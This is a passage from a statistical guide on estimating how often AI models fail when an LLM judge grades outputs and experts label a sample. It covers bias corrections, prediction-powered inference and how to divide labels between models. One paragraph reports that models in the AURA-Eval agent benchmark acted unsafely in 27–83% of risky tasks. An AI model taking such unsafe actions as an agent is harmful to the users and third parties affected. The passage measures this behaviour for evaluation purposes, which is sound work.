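They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. They estimated each model's win rate, so a "failure" here is a lost comparison, which is not rare. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the calibration labels were a random 10% of the votes, chosen without the adaptive rule. Across six models, the 95% intervals covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The true win rates of the two best models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were only 6 points apart.

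With intervals that wide, correcting each model's win rate can make a ranking worse. When Gemini-3-Flash was the judge, the raw win rates put all six models in the right order in none of 100 random splits, and the corrected rates did so in 37. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the raw rates were right in 86 splits and the corrected rates in only 46. GPT-4.1 already ordered the models fairly well, so the correction mostly added noise. With 40% of the votes as calibration labels, the corrected rates were right in 75 splits and the raw rates in 61.

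### Expert labels without the judge

An evaluator could also label a random sample of outputs, count the failures and ignore the judge. The variance is then $\pi(1-\pi)/n$. In the simulation above, 200 such labels at a failure rate of 10% would give a margin of ±4.2 points, half that of the corrected estimate.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than plain counting, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a large random calibration sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the failure rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. A judge with 95% for both helps only if the failure rate is between 6.3% and 93.7%. At 99% for both, the failure rate still has to be above 1.0%. In the running example, where the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the correction would need about twice as many labels as plain counting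 for model A and nearly nine times as many for model B.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues placed on this scale met the condition. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena and involved the model Alpaca-13B, with user votes treated as the truth. The judges ranged from GPT-4.1-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which was among the closest to the boundary. The result depends on the task as well as the judge. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition for GPT-4's win rate.

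Choi and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models and questions with known answers. Eight models took MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and each graded the answers of the other seven. Even with the oracle split, the correction needed fewer labels than plain counting in only 6 of the 56 pairings. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 graded Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as ignoring them. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge can often be right just by accepting most answers. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, the correction did not need fewer labels than plain counting in any pairing.

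### Finding the failures to label

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out the effort of finding enough failures. The rule's first step requires ten failures, which experts can find only by labelling. At a failure rate of 2.8%, they would have to label about 360 random outputs, so the pilot alone would exceed a budget of 200 labels.

The choice of split also hardly matters if experts read random outputs until they find enough failures. The best split of 200 has 14 failures and 186 non-failures, but experts would have to read about 500 outputs to find 14 failures. They would then have about 490 labelled non-failures and no reason to discard any.

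If the evaluator takes the ten failures only from flagged outputs, the judge's estimated sensitivity will be 100%, because the judge has caught every failure among them. This is the most extreme form of verification bias. The approach needs only about 24 labels, since 42% of flagged outputs in this example are failures, but the corrected failure rate falls to 2.1% even with the correct specificity. If the evaluator also takes all the non-failures from unflagged outputs, the estimated specificity will be 100% too. The correction then changes nothing, and the reported failure rate is the raw flag rate of 5%, nearly twice the true rate.

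Labelling some flagged and some unflagged items, and weighting each group by its size, fixes this. But that sample is stratified by flag, so the number of failures in it is left to chance.

### Prediction-powered inference

Experts could instead label a simple random sample of the outputs that the judge has graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen and colleagues, compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference for this design. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the flag rate and subtracts the judge's signed error, estimated from the labelled sample, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

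Chen and colleagues prove that even the original version has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. The reason is easiest to see by writing the estimates in one form. Let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar f$ be the shares of failures and flags in the labelled sample, and $f$ the flag rate among all outputs. Then

$$\hat\pi = \bar\pi + \lambda\,(f - \bar f)$$

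The second term adjusts for a labelled sample that happens to contain too many or too few flagged outputs. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original prediction-powered estimate. Rogan-Gladen is the same formula with $\lambda = 1/J$, where $J$ is estimated from the labelled sample. When the flag rate is known almost exactly, the best value of $\lambda$ is $v - m$, the flag precision minus the missed-failure share.

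The variance is a parabola in $\lambda$ with its minimum at $\lambda = v - m$, which is at most 1. The original prediction-powered estimate uses $\lambda = 1$, and Rogan-Gladen uses $\lambda = 1/J$, which is at least 1. Rogan-Gladen is therefore always at least as far from the minimum as the original estimate, and usually much further.

Suppose experts label 200 random outputs from the 5% example and find six failures, five of which the judge flagged. The judge also flagged nine non-failures, so it flagged 7% of the sample, compared with 5% of all outputs. The expert labels alone give a failure rate of 3.0%. With $J$ at 0.79 and $v - m$ at 0.35, Rogan-Gladen gives 0.5%, the original prediction-powered estimate 1.0% and the tuned one 2.3%. The true rate is 2.8%. Rogan-Gladen over-adjusts because it subtracts the equivalent of five failures for the sample's four extra flags, even though most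 flags are false alarms.

For a yes-or-no judge, the estimate with $\lambda = v - m$ equals the two-row formula from the first section, $f v + (1-f)\,m$. Rogan-Gladen with weighted labels gives the same number, so its extra variance here comes from leaving out the weights, not from the correction formula.

For the 5% example, the formulas give these standard errors with 200 labels and an exactly known flag rate:

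| Method and labels | Outputs experts must read | Standard error of failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 failures and 100 non-failures | about 3,600 | 2.31 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 26 and 174 (Lee and colleagues' rule) | about 940 | 1.78 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 14 and 186 (exact split) | about 500 | 1.75 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 200 | 1.80 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned, random sample | 200 | 1.33 |
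| Judge ignored, random sample | 200 | 1.16 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, random sample | 200 | 0.98 |
| Flag-stratified, 47 flagged and 153 unflagged | 200 | 0.75 |

The first three rows assume that experts find the failures by reading random outputs, and that the estimate uses only the 200 labels in the chosen split. Even the best split by true class barely improves on a random sample. The flag-stratified sample does far better than either, and the evaluator can draw it without knowing which outputs are failures.

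The untuned prediction-powered estimate is less precise than using the expert labels alone, because false alarms outnumber real failures here and each one adds noise. Tuning removes that problem in large samples, but a weak judge still adds little precision. Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models and treated a random 10% as labelled. Their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. The ordinary formula for a proportion would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the same 41 to 49 labelled votes without a judge. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a $J$ of only 0.14 to 0.46 and seem to have added no precision.

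*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found much the same when it used judges to predict workers' ratings. The prediction-assisted estimates typically varied as much from sample to sample as estimates from human labels alone, and their intervals were wider at every budget. The raw judge scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the ratings, so even ideal tuning can reduce the standard error by at most about 4%.

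### When the failure rate shifts

Lee and colleagues accept that prediction-powered methods can have lower variance. They still defend Rogan-Gladen, arguing that calibration labels often don't come from the outputs under evaluation. A team may have collected them months earlier and included many failures to study the judge's mistakes. Flag precision and the missed-failure share depend on the failure rate, so they don't carry over from such a set. Sensitivity and specificity can carry over if the judge treats failures and non-failures in the new outputs as it did in the old ones.

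The difference can be large. Suppose half the calibration set is failures and the judge has the same sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 97% on it. The judge flags 39% of that set, 11 points below the true failure rate of 50%. Prediction-powered inference would therefore add 11 points to the new flag rate of 5%, giving an estimated failure rate of 16%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate of 2.8%.

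*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this defence on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, although the paper promotes a rival method. That method converts the judge's numerical scores into expected human verdicts. The test varied the share of positive cases in the calibration set and kept the share in the test set at about 51%. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the rival method's estimates were 14 points too low when the calibration share was 30% and 14 points too high when it was 70%. When the two shares matched, however, the rival method had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

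The two results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues assume a random sample of the same outputs and leave shifts in the failure rate to future work. An evaluator who can send a model's own outputs to experts avoids such shifts, and loses precision by using unweighted Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen is the safer choice when the set of labels is old or deliberately enriched. The error rates it uses can also, in principle, be reused across models, as Fiedler notes, while prediction-powered inference generally needs labels from each model.

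An old set of labels also lets researchers sample by true class, because experts have already sorted the outputs into failures and non-failures. Its failures must still resemble the new ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type may change how a judge behaves. If the old set contains mostly blatant failures and the new model's failures are subtle, the judge's sensitivity will be lower on the new outputs than on the old ones, and the corrected failure rate will be too low.

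## How many labels each compared model should get

An evaluator who compares several models usually has one labelling budget, which must be divided between the models before each model's share can be split between flagged and unflagged outputs. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave similar numbers of labels to the five newest of the 11 models they tested. They asked the models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. In all three settings, past decisions had changed the outcomes in the data. Staff at a child-welfare hotline, for example, want to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody investigates. But caseworkers did investigate some of the children in the hotline's records, and those children's families got help. Code that trains on all the records without adjusting for this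 predicts the wrong quantity, and counts here as a failure.

### Validating five models, then one more

Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. It read each response, decided whether the code estimated the intended outcome, and answered four other questions about the accompanying explanation. Zhang and Coston had validated the judge on six older models before adding five newer ones, which produced 840 responses each. One author then labelled a core sample of 105 responses, 21 per newer model, covering all seven prompts in all three settings. A second sample had nine responses per model, chosen because they were hard to score.

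Then Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it replaced Sonnet 5 in the comparison. The 30 labels on Sonnet 5 no longer described any model in the study, so the author labelled 21 responses from the new one. The judge agreed with the author as follows:

| What the judge assessed | Core sample (of 105) | Hard cases (of 45) | Sonnet 5.5 (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code estimates the intended outcome | 104 | 45 | 21 |
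| Explanation describes the code accurately | 102 | 43 | 20 |
| Response names a required assumption | 98 | 40 | 18 |
| Explanation acknowledges the effect of past decisions | 95 | 39 | 20 |
| How firmly the response claims to estimate the intended outcome | 92 | 40 | 16 |

A judge can have high agreement with expert labels and still miss every inaccurate explanation. The second row shows 97% agreement in the core sample, but the judge marked all 105 explanations as accurate, including the three that the author found inaccurate. Its observed sensitivity was zero, with a 95% interval from 0% to 71%. In the main child-welfare results, it marked only one of the newer models' 1,050 explanations as inaccurate. If the author's rate of three in 105 from the core sample held there, about 30 would be inaccurate.

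The judge did much better on the code itself, the study's main measure. But Zhang and Coston report agreement by sample, not by model, so the one disagreement in the core sample could involve any of the five models.

### What 21 labels can establish

If the judge and the expert agree on all 21 of a model's outputs, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement still starts at 84%. The lower limit comes from solving $p^{21} = 0.025$, since a judge with a lower rate of agreement than that would get a perfect score less than 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

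| Labels per model | Lower limit, perfect agreement | Lower limit, one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 66% | 52% |
| 21 | 84% | 76% |
| 30 | 88% | 83% |
| 72 | 95% | 93% |
| 105 | 97% | 95% |

The last row is for the five models pooled, and it applies to each of them only if the judge is equally accurate on all five. Adding the nine hard cases to a model's 21 core labels doesn't give it 30 labels representative of its usual outputs, because the nine were chosen for their difficulty.

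The judge agreed with the author on 76% of Sonnet 5.5's 21 labeled claims about the intended outcome, compared with 88% in the core sample. With only 21 labels, the interval around the 76% runs from 53% to 92%, so the judge may be much worse on Sonnet 5.5 than on the core sample, or slightly better.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate because each model had so few failures. In the core sample, the two raters disagreed on the code for one of 105 responses, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance, was 0.947. These figures imply that one rater marked 10 responses as failures and the other marked 11, or about two per model on average. A judge that catches both of a model's failures could still have a sensitivity anywhere from 16% to 100%.

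The labeled sample included so few failures because it gave every prompt equal weight, while nearly all the failures came from one prompt, which offered no guidance on method. In the main results, the newer models failed on 296 of 450 responses to that prompt, but on only 5 of 1,350 responses to the three prompts that described the setting in ordinary language. If all 21 labels per model had gone to the prompt without guidance, they would have included about 14 failures on average. If the judge caught all 14, the lower limit for its sensitivity would be 77%. However, the sample would include fewer acceptable responses, and so provide less information about false alarms.

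*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) compared far more models, 20 in all, on whether they act safely as agents when a task turns risky. Its 84 human-checked safety verdicts came from four of the 20, all leading commercial models, so those four again had an average of 21 labels each. A panel of five judges agreed with the human verdict on 66 of the 84, or 79% (95% interval 69% to 86%). The other 16 models had no safety labels in this sample, so any correction to their failure rates would have to assume that the judges err on them as they do on the four. That assumption matters because the models behaved so differently. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, the leading models acted unsafely 27–40% of the time and general open-weight models 58–83%.

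Shang and colleagues checked whether the judges favoured models from their own companies by replacing the judge from the same company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rescoring. No model's rate of safe actions moved by more than 2 points. This is some evidence against favouritism, but comparing judges with one another can't reveal mistakes they all make.

### Dividing labels between two models

Suppose the aim is to estimate each model's failure rate from its own labels and then compare the rates. With the best split between flagged and unflagged outputs, the variance for a model with $n$ labels simplifies to $S^2/n$, where

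$$S = f\sqrt{v(1-v)} + (1-f)\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

As before, $f$ is the flag rate, $v$ the flag precision and $m$ the missed-failure share. $S$ acts as the model's standard deviation per label. It is larger for models that fail more often, and for models on which the judge's verdicts are less informative about which outputs failed.

The variance of the difference between two models' failure rates is then

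$$\frac{S_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{S_B^2}{n_B}$$

With a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_A/n_B = S_A/S_B$. It is Neyman allocation again, applied to models instead of piles.

A ratio of failure rates needs a different rule, because what counts is each rate's error relative to its own size. An error of 0.2 points hardly matters for a rate of 4% but is half of a rate of 0.4%. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

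$$\frac{(S_A/\pi_A)^2}{n_A} + \frac{(S_B/\pi_B)^2}{n_B}$$

where $\pi$ is the failure rate. The best division is now

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{S_A/\pi_A}{S_B/\pi_B}$$

The model in the worked example on splitting labels, here called A, has a flag rate of 5%, precision of 60% and a missed-failure share of 1%, which gives a failure rate of 3.95%. A safer hypothetical model, B, has the same precision but a flag rate of 0.5% and a missed-failure share of 0.1%, which gives a failure rate of 0.40%.

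For A, $S$ is 0.0245 + 0.0945 = 0.119. For B, it is 0.0024 + 0.0314 = 0.034. To estimate the difference, A should get 3.5 times as many labels as B. For the ratio, the relative standard deviations are 0.119 / 0.0395 = 3.0 for A and 0.034 / 0.0040 = 8.5 for B, so B should get 2.8 times as many labels as A. With 600 labels in total:

| Division | Labels for A / B | Standard error of difference (points) | 95% interval for ratio (true value 9.9) |
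|---|---|---|---|
| Best for difference | 467 / 133 | 0.62 | 2.3 to 43 |
| Equal | 300 / 300 | 0.71 | 3.6 to 27 |
| Best for ratio | 157 / 443 | 0.96 | 3.9 to 25 |

The evaluator has to decide before labelling starts whether the difference between the models' failure rates or their ratio matters, because the two call for opposite allocations. To estimate how many fewer failures per thousand outputs we would get by switching from A to B, the evaluator needs the difference, and most of the uncertainty comes from A. Estimating how many times safer B is requires the ratio, where most of the uncertainty comes from B. When failures are rare and the judge is about equally informative on both models, $S$ grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate. A model that fails ten times as often should therefore get about three times as many labels for a difference and about a third as many for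 a ratio.

The number of labels a model should get depends on more than its failure rate. A third model could have the same 3.95% failure rate and 5% flag rate as A, but with only 20% of the judge's flags correct. The judge would then catch a quarter of its failures, compared with three-quarters of A's. Its $S$ would be 0.185, so it should get about 55% more labels than A.

The intervals for the ratio are also optimistic, because they rely on an approximation that works poorly when experts find very few failures. Even if B gets 443 labels, only about 411 of them go to unflagged outputs, and two times out of three the experts won't find a single missed failure there. The estimate for B then rests on its flagged outputs alone. The evaluator can still put a ceiling on B's failure rate. No missed failures in 411 labels rules out a missed-failure share above about 0.7% at 95% confidence, and adding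 the 0.3% of outputs that are flagged failures puts B at no more than about 1%. (This ignores the error in B's flag precision, which is small by comparison.)

Herman Chernoff and Yoel Haitovsky studied the general problem in *Locally optimal design for comparing two probabilities from binomial data subject to misclassification* (1990). A locally optimal design is best for particular assumed values of the unknown rates. The formulas here have the same limitation, since nobody knows $S$ before the experts start work.

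### More than two models

With several models, the best division depends on which comparisons matter. Often one model is a baseline, such as the version now in use, and the evaluator compares each of $k$ candidates with it. Any error in the baseline's failure rate then affects all $k$ differences, while an error in a candidate's rate affects only one. The sum of the variances is

$$\frac{k\,S_0^2}{n_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{S_i^2}{n_i}$$

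where 0 marks the baseline. This is smallest when the baseline's labels are proportional to $\sqrt{k}\,S_0$ and each candidate's to $S_i$. If all the models have the same $S$, the baseline should get $\sqrt{k}$ times as many labels as each candidate. With four candidates it gets twice as many, so Zhang and Coston's 105 core labels would have gone 35 to a baseline and 17 or 18 to each of the others. The gain over an equal division is modest, about 10% fewer labels for the same precision. With 19 candidates, it would be 28%.

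If every pair of models matters equally, each model appears in the same number of comparisons, so the extra factor cancels and each model's share of the labels is proportional to its $S$. For ratios, both rules hold with $S/\pi$ in place of $S$.

Suppose A is the current model, the four candidates all resemble B, and the budget is 1,500 labels. Rounded, the best divisions are:

| Comparison | Labels for A | Labels for each candidate |
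|---|---|---|
| Differences from A | 956 | 136 |
| Ratios to A | 226 | 318 |
| Differences, all pairs | 701 | 200 |
| Ratios, all pairs | 122 | 344 |
| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 |

These divisions minimise the total variance, but some individual comparisons can still be imprecise. In the third row, the standard error of the difference between two candidates is 0.34 points, while the candidates fail only 0.40% of the time. Those labels would show that A is worse than the candidates but would hardly distinguish the candidates from one another. An evaluator who has already decided to replace A and wants to choose its successor should leave A out of the calculation.

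### When equal numbers are a sensible default

For two models, an equal division never needs more than twice as many labels as the best division. In the example, it needs 31% more for the difference and 23% more for the ratio. An evaluator who plans for the ratio and then reports the difference needs about 2.4 times as many labels as with the best division for the difference, and the opposite mistake needs about 2.5 times as many as the best division for the ratio. Equal numbers are a reasonable compromise for the many evaluations that report both or leave readers to work out whichever they want.

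Equal numbers of labels also suit an evaluator who mainly wants to know whether two failure rates differ. *Optimal allocation to maximize the power of two-sample tests for binary response* (Azriel, Mandel and Rinott, 2012) examines tests of whether two treatments have the same success rate. When the true rates are close, Neyman allocation is nearly equal because the two standard deviations are nearly the same. When the rates are further apart, the best division depends on their values but stays fairly close to equal. Azriel and colleagues found the same in small samples, and point out that an equal design doesn't require knowing the rates in advance. Their setting has no judge, and when there is one, equal failure rates imply equal numbers of labels only if the judge is about equally informative on both models.

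A small pilot sample is a poor basis for dividing labels unequally between models. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) analyses experiments with two groups, in which researchers estimate each group's standard deviation from a pilot and divide the main sample accordingly. Compared with an equal division, this method can at best halve the variance of the estimated difference between the groups, even with perfect estimates of the standard deviations, while bad estimates can increase it without limit. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, an equal division was better whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. For a more skewed distribution, the range widened to 0.49–2.22.

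Rare failures produce very skewed data. Cai and Rafi trace the problem to kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from a few extreme values. It is 3 for a normal distribution, but about 23 for a yes-or-no outcome with a 4% rate and about 250 at 0.4%. A random pilot of 21 outputs from each of A and B will contain no failures from A 43% of the time and none from B 92% of the time. A model without failures has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the formula would give it no further labels. If the pilot does include a failure from B, B's estimated failure rate is at least 4.8%, which is higher than A's true rate. The evaluator can't learn from a pilot of this size that A should get 3.5 times as many labels.

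Statisticians have proposed compromises. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 1975 design that uses the preliminary sample to choose between a proportional division and an estimated Neyman one. Cai and Rafi tried several methods in simulations and preferred one that moves the estimated division closer to equal.

The judge's flag rates are often a better guide than a pilot, since they require no expert labels and come from every output. Dividing labels in proportion to the square root of each model's flag rate gives A about 3.2 times as many labels as B, which is close to the best division for estimating the difference between them. This rule works less well when most flags are false alarms, because false alarms bring the flag rates closer together. In the example from the first section, the models fail 5% and 1% of the time, but the judge flags 8.75% and 5.75% of their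 outputs. The rule would give the worse model 1.2 times as many labels as the other, but the best ratio is 2.2. Even so, it needs only 7% more labels than the best division, while an equal division needs 14% more.

Giving each model the same number of labels is a bad choice in at least one common case, when a baseline fails much more often than the candidates and the evaluator wants to measure their differences from the baseline. With A as the baseline and four candidates like B, an equal division needs 2.2 times as many labels as the best division. The factor-of-two limit therefore does not hold for more than two models.

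### A minimum for every model

The formulas assign few labels to a model that seems to have few failures, and so few labels are unlikely to correct that impression if it is wrong. The confidence-based rule that Liu and colleagues tested had this weakness within a single model. The risk is greater when comparing models, because a judge may miss more of one model's failures than another's. That model would look safe because of its low flag rate, and the formula for differences would assign the expert labels to other models.

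Some failures also matter more than others, which a formula that only minimises variance does not account for. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) examines which prompts to label when deciding whether to accept a new version of a model. Evidence for an update builds up slowly if the design gives a prompt few labels relative to the harm the update could do there. Neyman allocation can give such prompts too few labels, and in one example it labels one prompt about a sixth as often as another. The same reasoning applies to a model that rarely fails but whose failures would be serious.

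The minimum number of labels depends on how large a missed-failure share the evaluator needs to rule out. If experts find no failures among $n$ unflagged outputs, the missed-failure share is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 5% therefore takes 59 unflagged labels, above 2% takes 149, and above 1% takes 299. With only 21, a share of 13% cannot be ruled out. If the evaluator sets a standard for overall agreement instead, each model needs 72 randomly chosen labels with no disagreements to put the lower confidence limit on agreement at 95%, or 110 with one disagreement.

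A minimum adds very little variance when the formula already gives the safer model a fair number of labels. In the example with 600 labels, the best division for estimating the difference gives B 133 labels. Raising that to 150 increases the variance by 0.4%, and raising it to 200 increases it by about 6%. An evaluator can therefore give every model its minimum first and then divide the remaining labels by whichever rule fits the comparison. If a new version is likely to come out before the study ends, as happened to Zhang and Coston, it makes sense to reserve enough labels for one more model's minimum.

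## Allocating labels in rounds across models and flags

The best division of labels depends on rates that an evaluator can learn only by labelling. The evaluator can label in two rounds and use the first to plan the second. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) develops such a method for medical records. The method sets the number of labels for every combination of model and flag at once, whereas the formulas in the previous section first divided the labels between models.

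### From patient charts to judges

The records came from HIV clinics. Researchers use the clinics' databases to study, for example, whether patients new to antiretroviral drugs at enrollment were more likely to develop an AIDS-related illness within a year of starting treatment. The databases contain errors, which trained auditors can correct by reading the patients' charts. At one clinic in Nashville, checking about 4,000 patients costs more than $60,000 a year, so many research groups can check only a sample.

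Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. The first phase collects cheap, error-prone data on everyone, and the second collects accurate data on a chosen subset. In multi-wave sampling, the second phase takes place in rounds, and each round can use what the earlier ones found. The parts of the problem correspond to those of a judge evaluation:

| Medical records | Judge evaluation |
|---|---|
| Illness recorded in the database | Output flagged by the judge |
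| Illness confirmed in the chart | Failure according to the expert |
| Exposure, such as being new to treatment | Which model wrote the output |
| Odds of illness, exposed against unexposed | Odds of failure, one model against the other |

In a database, both the exposure and the outcome can contain errors. Evaluation with a judge is simpler because the evaluator knows which model wrote each output, so only the outcome can be wrong. Lotspeich and colleagues aim to estimate the log odds ratio as precisely as possible. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two models' failure rates.

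### The five designs

Lotspeich and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which records to check. In terms of judges, they are:

- **Simple random sampling** ignores both the flag and the model.
- **Balance on the flag** takes equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, whichever model wrote them.
- **Joint balance** takes equal numbers from each combination of flag and model, which means four groups for two models.
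- **The optimal design** takes whatever numbers from the four groups minimise the variance of the log odds ratio. It requires the true failure and error rates, so it serves only as a benchmark in simulations.
- **The two-round design** spends half the labels on joint balance, estimates the rates from them, and chooses the second half as if those estimates were true.

The equal split of labels between the two rounds follows a 2015 study by McIsaac and Cook. They found that replanning after every record was very efficient but often impractical, and that two rounds came close to the optimum. A larger first round gives better estimates but leaves fewer labels to allocate using them.

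### Searching for the optimal numbers

We can calculate the variance of the log odds ratio for any candidate design from the assumed rates. A labelled record gives information about both the true and the recorded outcome, and an unlabelled record gives information only about the recorded outcome. We get the variance by adding up the information from all the records. In general no formula gives the best design, so Lotspeich and colleagues search for it with an adaptive grid, which starts coarse and becomes finer around the best design found so far.

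The preprint *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) gives an example with 10,000 records, in groups of 5,297, 1,130, 2,655 and 918, and a budget of 400 labels. Its supplement gives the size of each grid.

1. Every group gets a minimum of 10 labels. The search divides the other 360 in steps of 15, which gives 2,925 possible designs, and calculates the variance of each. The best has 10, 115, 85 and 190 labels.
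2. It then tries the 134 designs within 15 labels of that one in every group, in steps of 5. The same design wins.
3. Finally it tries the 491 designs within 5 labels, in steps of 1. The winner has 11, 114, 84 and 191.

The search examines 3,550 designs, whereas using a one-label grid from the start would mean examining 7.9 million. The minimum of 10 prevents empty groups, in which the analysis could not estimate errors. In this example, the last two steps reduced the variance by less than 0.01%, so the exact numbers hardly matter.

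An evaluator who lets every model have its own sensitivity and specificity doesn't need the search. The variance is then a sum of four terms, one per group, and Neyman allocation gives the best numbers directly. If a group makes up a share $w$ of its model's outputs and a share $p$ of the group are failures, its labels should be proportional to

$$\frac{w\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is that model's failure rate. For the difference between two failure rates, the denominator drops out. The search is useful when the analysis assumes some link between the error rates on different models, as Lotspeich and colleagues' does.

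### How much the designs gained in simulations

The preprint's supplement covers the case where only the outcome contains errors. Each simulation had 10,000 records and 400 labels. A tenth of the records were in the exposed group, and the true outcome rate in the unexposed group was 30%. The table gives each design's efficiency, which is the optimal design's variance divided by that design's variance, averaged over 1,000 runs. An efficiency of 0.5 means the design has twice the optimal design's variance.

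| Sensitivity / specificity of the record | Two-round | Joint balance | Balance on recorded outcome | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 50% / 90% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 90% / 50% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The two-round design came within about 15% of the optimum everywhere and beat joint balance in the first three rows. In the last row, the recorded outcome is no better than a coin toss. No group is then more informative than another, so joint balance is already about as good as any design, and the two-round design's variance was about 11% higher. Its first-round estimates were mostly noise, and they pulled the second round away from balance for no benefit. (An efficiency slightly above 1 is possible because the optimal design is guaranteed to be best only in large samples.)

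In simulations with errors in both outcome and exposure, designs with two and three rounds produced almost the same allocations and had similar variances.

Judge evaluations will usually gain less than the table suggests, partly because their groups are more even. A random sample of 400 of these records contains about 40 exposed patients and 360 unexposed. When the record carries no information, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/40 + 1/360, or 0.028, compared with 1/200 + 1/200, or 0.010, for joint balance. The ratio of 2.8 matches the simulation result in the last row, so the small exposed group accounts for the whole disadvantage of random sampling there. Models being compared usually have equal numbers of outputs, so random sampling doesn't have this disadvantage.

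The other reason is that the simulation assumed a link between the two kinds of error. Being in the exposed group multiplied the odds of a recorded illness by 1.3, whether or not the patient was really ill. For a judge, this would mean that if it raises more false alarms on one model, it also catches more of that model's failures, with the odds of a flag rising by the same factor in both cases. Labels on flagged outputs then show how the false-alarm rates differ and, under this assumption, how sensitivity differs. The optimal design therefore favoured records with a recorded illness in all of the first three rows, even the second, where the database missed half of the true cases. If each group's error rates can vary freely, the formula above gives the unflagged records in that row about two and a half times as many labels as the flagged ones.

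The same assumption explains most of the gain in the first row. If error rates were free to differ between the models, joint balance's variance would be within about 1% of the best possible, but in the simulation it was 35% above the best possible. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a judge errs equally on two models has no good reason to assume that it does.

Optimal designs also gain less when the original records are less accurate. In *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators*, Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026) simulated labeling 1,000 of 10,000 records in four rounds. A single round balanced on the recorded outcome had an efficiency, relative to their best multi-wave design, of 0.80–0.88 when the errors in the records were mild and 0.90–0.98 when they were severe.

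### A real audit that resembles a judge

The Nashville clinic had checked every chart, so Lotspeich and colleagues could draw many samples of 200 from its data and compare the results with the complete audit. Of the 2,012 patient records, 158 showed an AIDS-related illness. The published false positive rate of 63% must be the share of these 158 that the charts contradicted, because 63% of all patients without such an illness would be far more than the 6% of records that were wrong. By the same reading, about 1% of the patients with no recorded illness had one. In a judge's terms, the flag rate was 8%, flag precision was 37% and the missed-failure share was 1%. These figures imply a failure rate of about 4%, a sensitivity of roughly three-quarters and a specificity of 95%, close to those of the judge in the first section's example.

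| Design (200 charts) | Average number with a recorded illness | Standard error of log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 1.00 |
| Balance on recorded outcome | 100 | 0.39 |
| Joint balance | 94 | 0.40 |
| Two-round | 137 | 0.37 |
| All 2,012 charts | 158 | 0.26 |

Both balanced designs did far better than random sampling, but the second round reduced the variance by only another 13–14%. Random sampling failed to give a stable estimate in 118 of 1,000 samples because those samples contained so few confirmed illnesses or exposures. The search for the two-round design failed in 40. Lotspeich and colleagues left out the samples where either failure occurred, but an evaluator gets only one sample and would have to use another design if the search failed.

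The two-round design used more than two-thirds of its labels on charts with a recorded illness. With free error rates, the formula would have put about 29% there. Part of the difference probably comes from the assumed link between the two groups' errors, which again makes missed illnesses matter less for the odds ratio. The small first round may also have contributed, because it included only about 50 charts without a recorded illness. If 1% of such charts have a missed illness, a sample of that size contains none 60% of the time.

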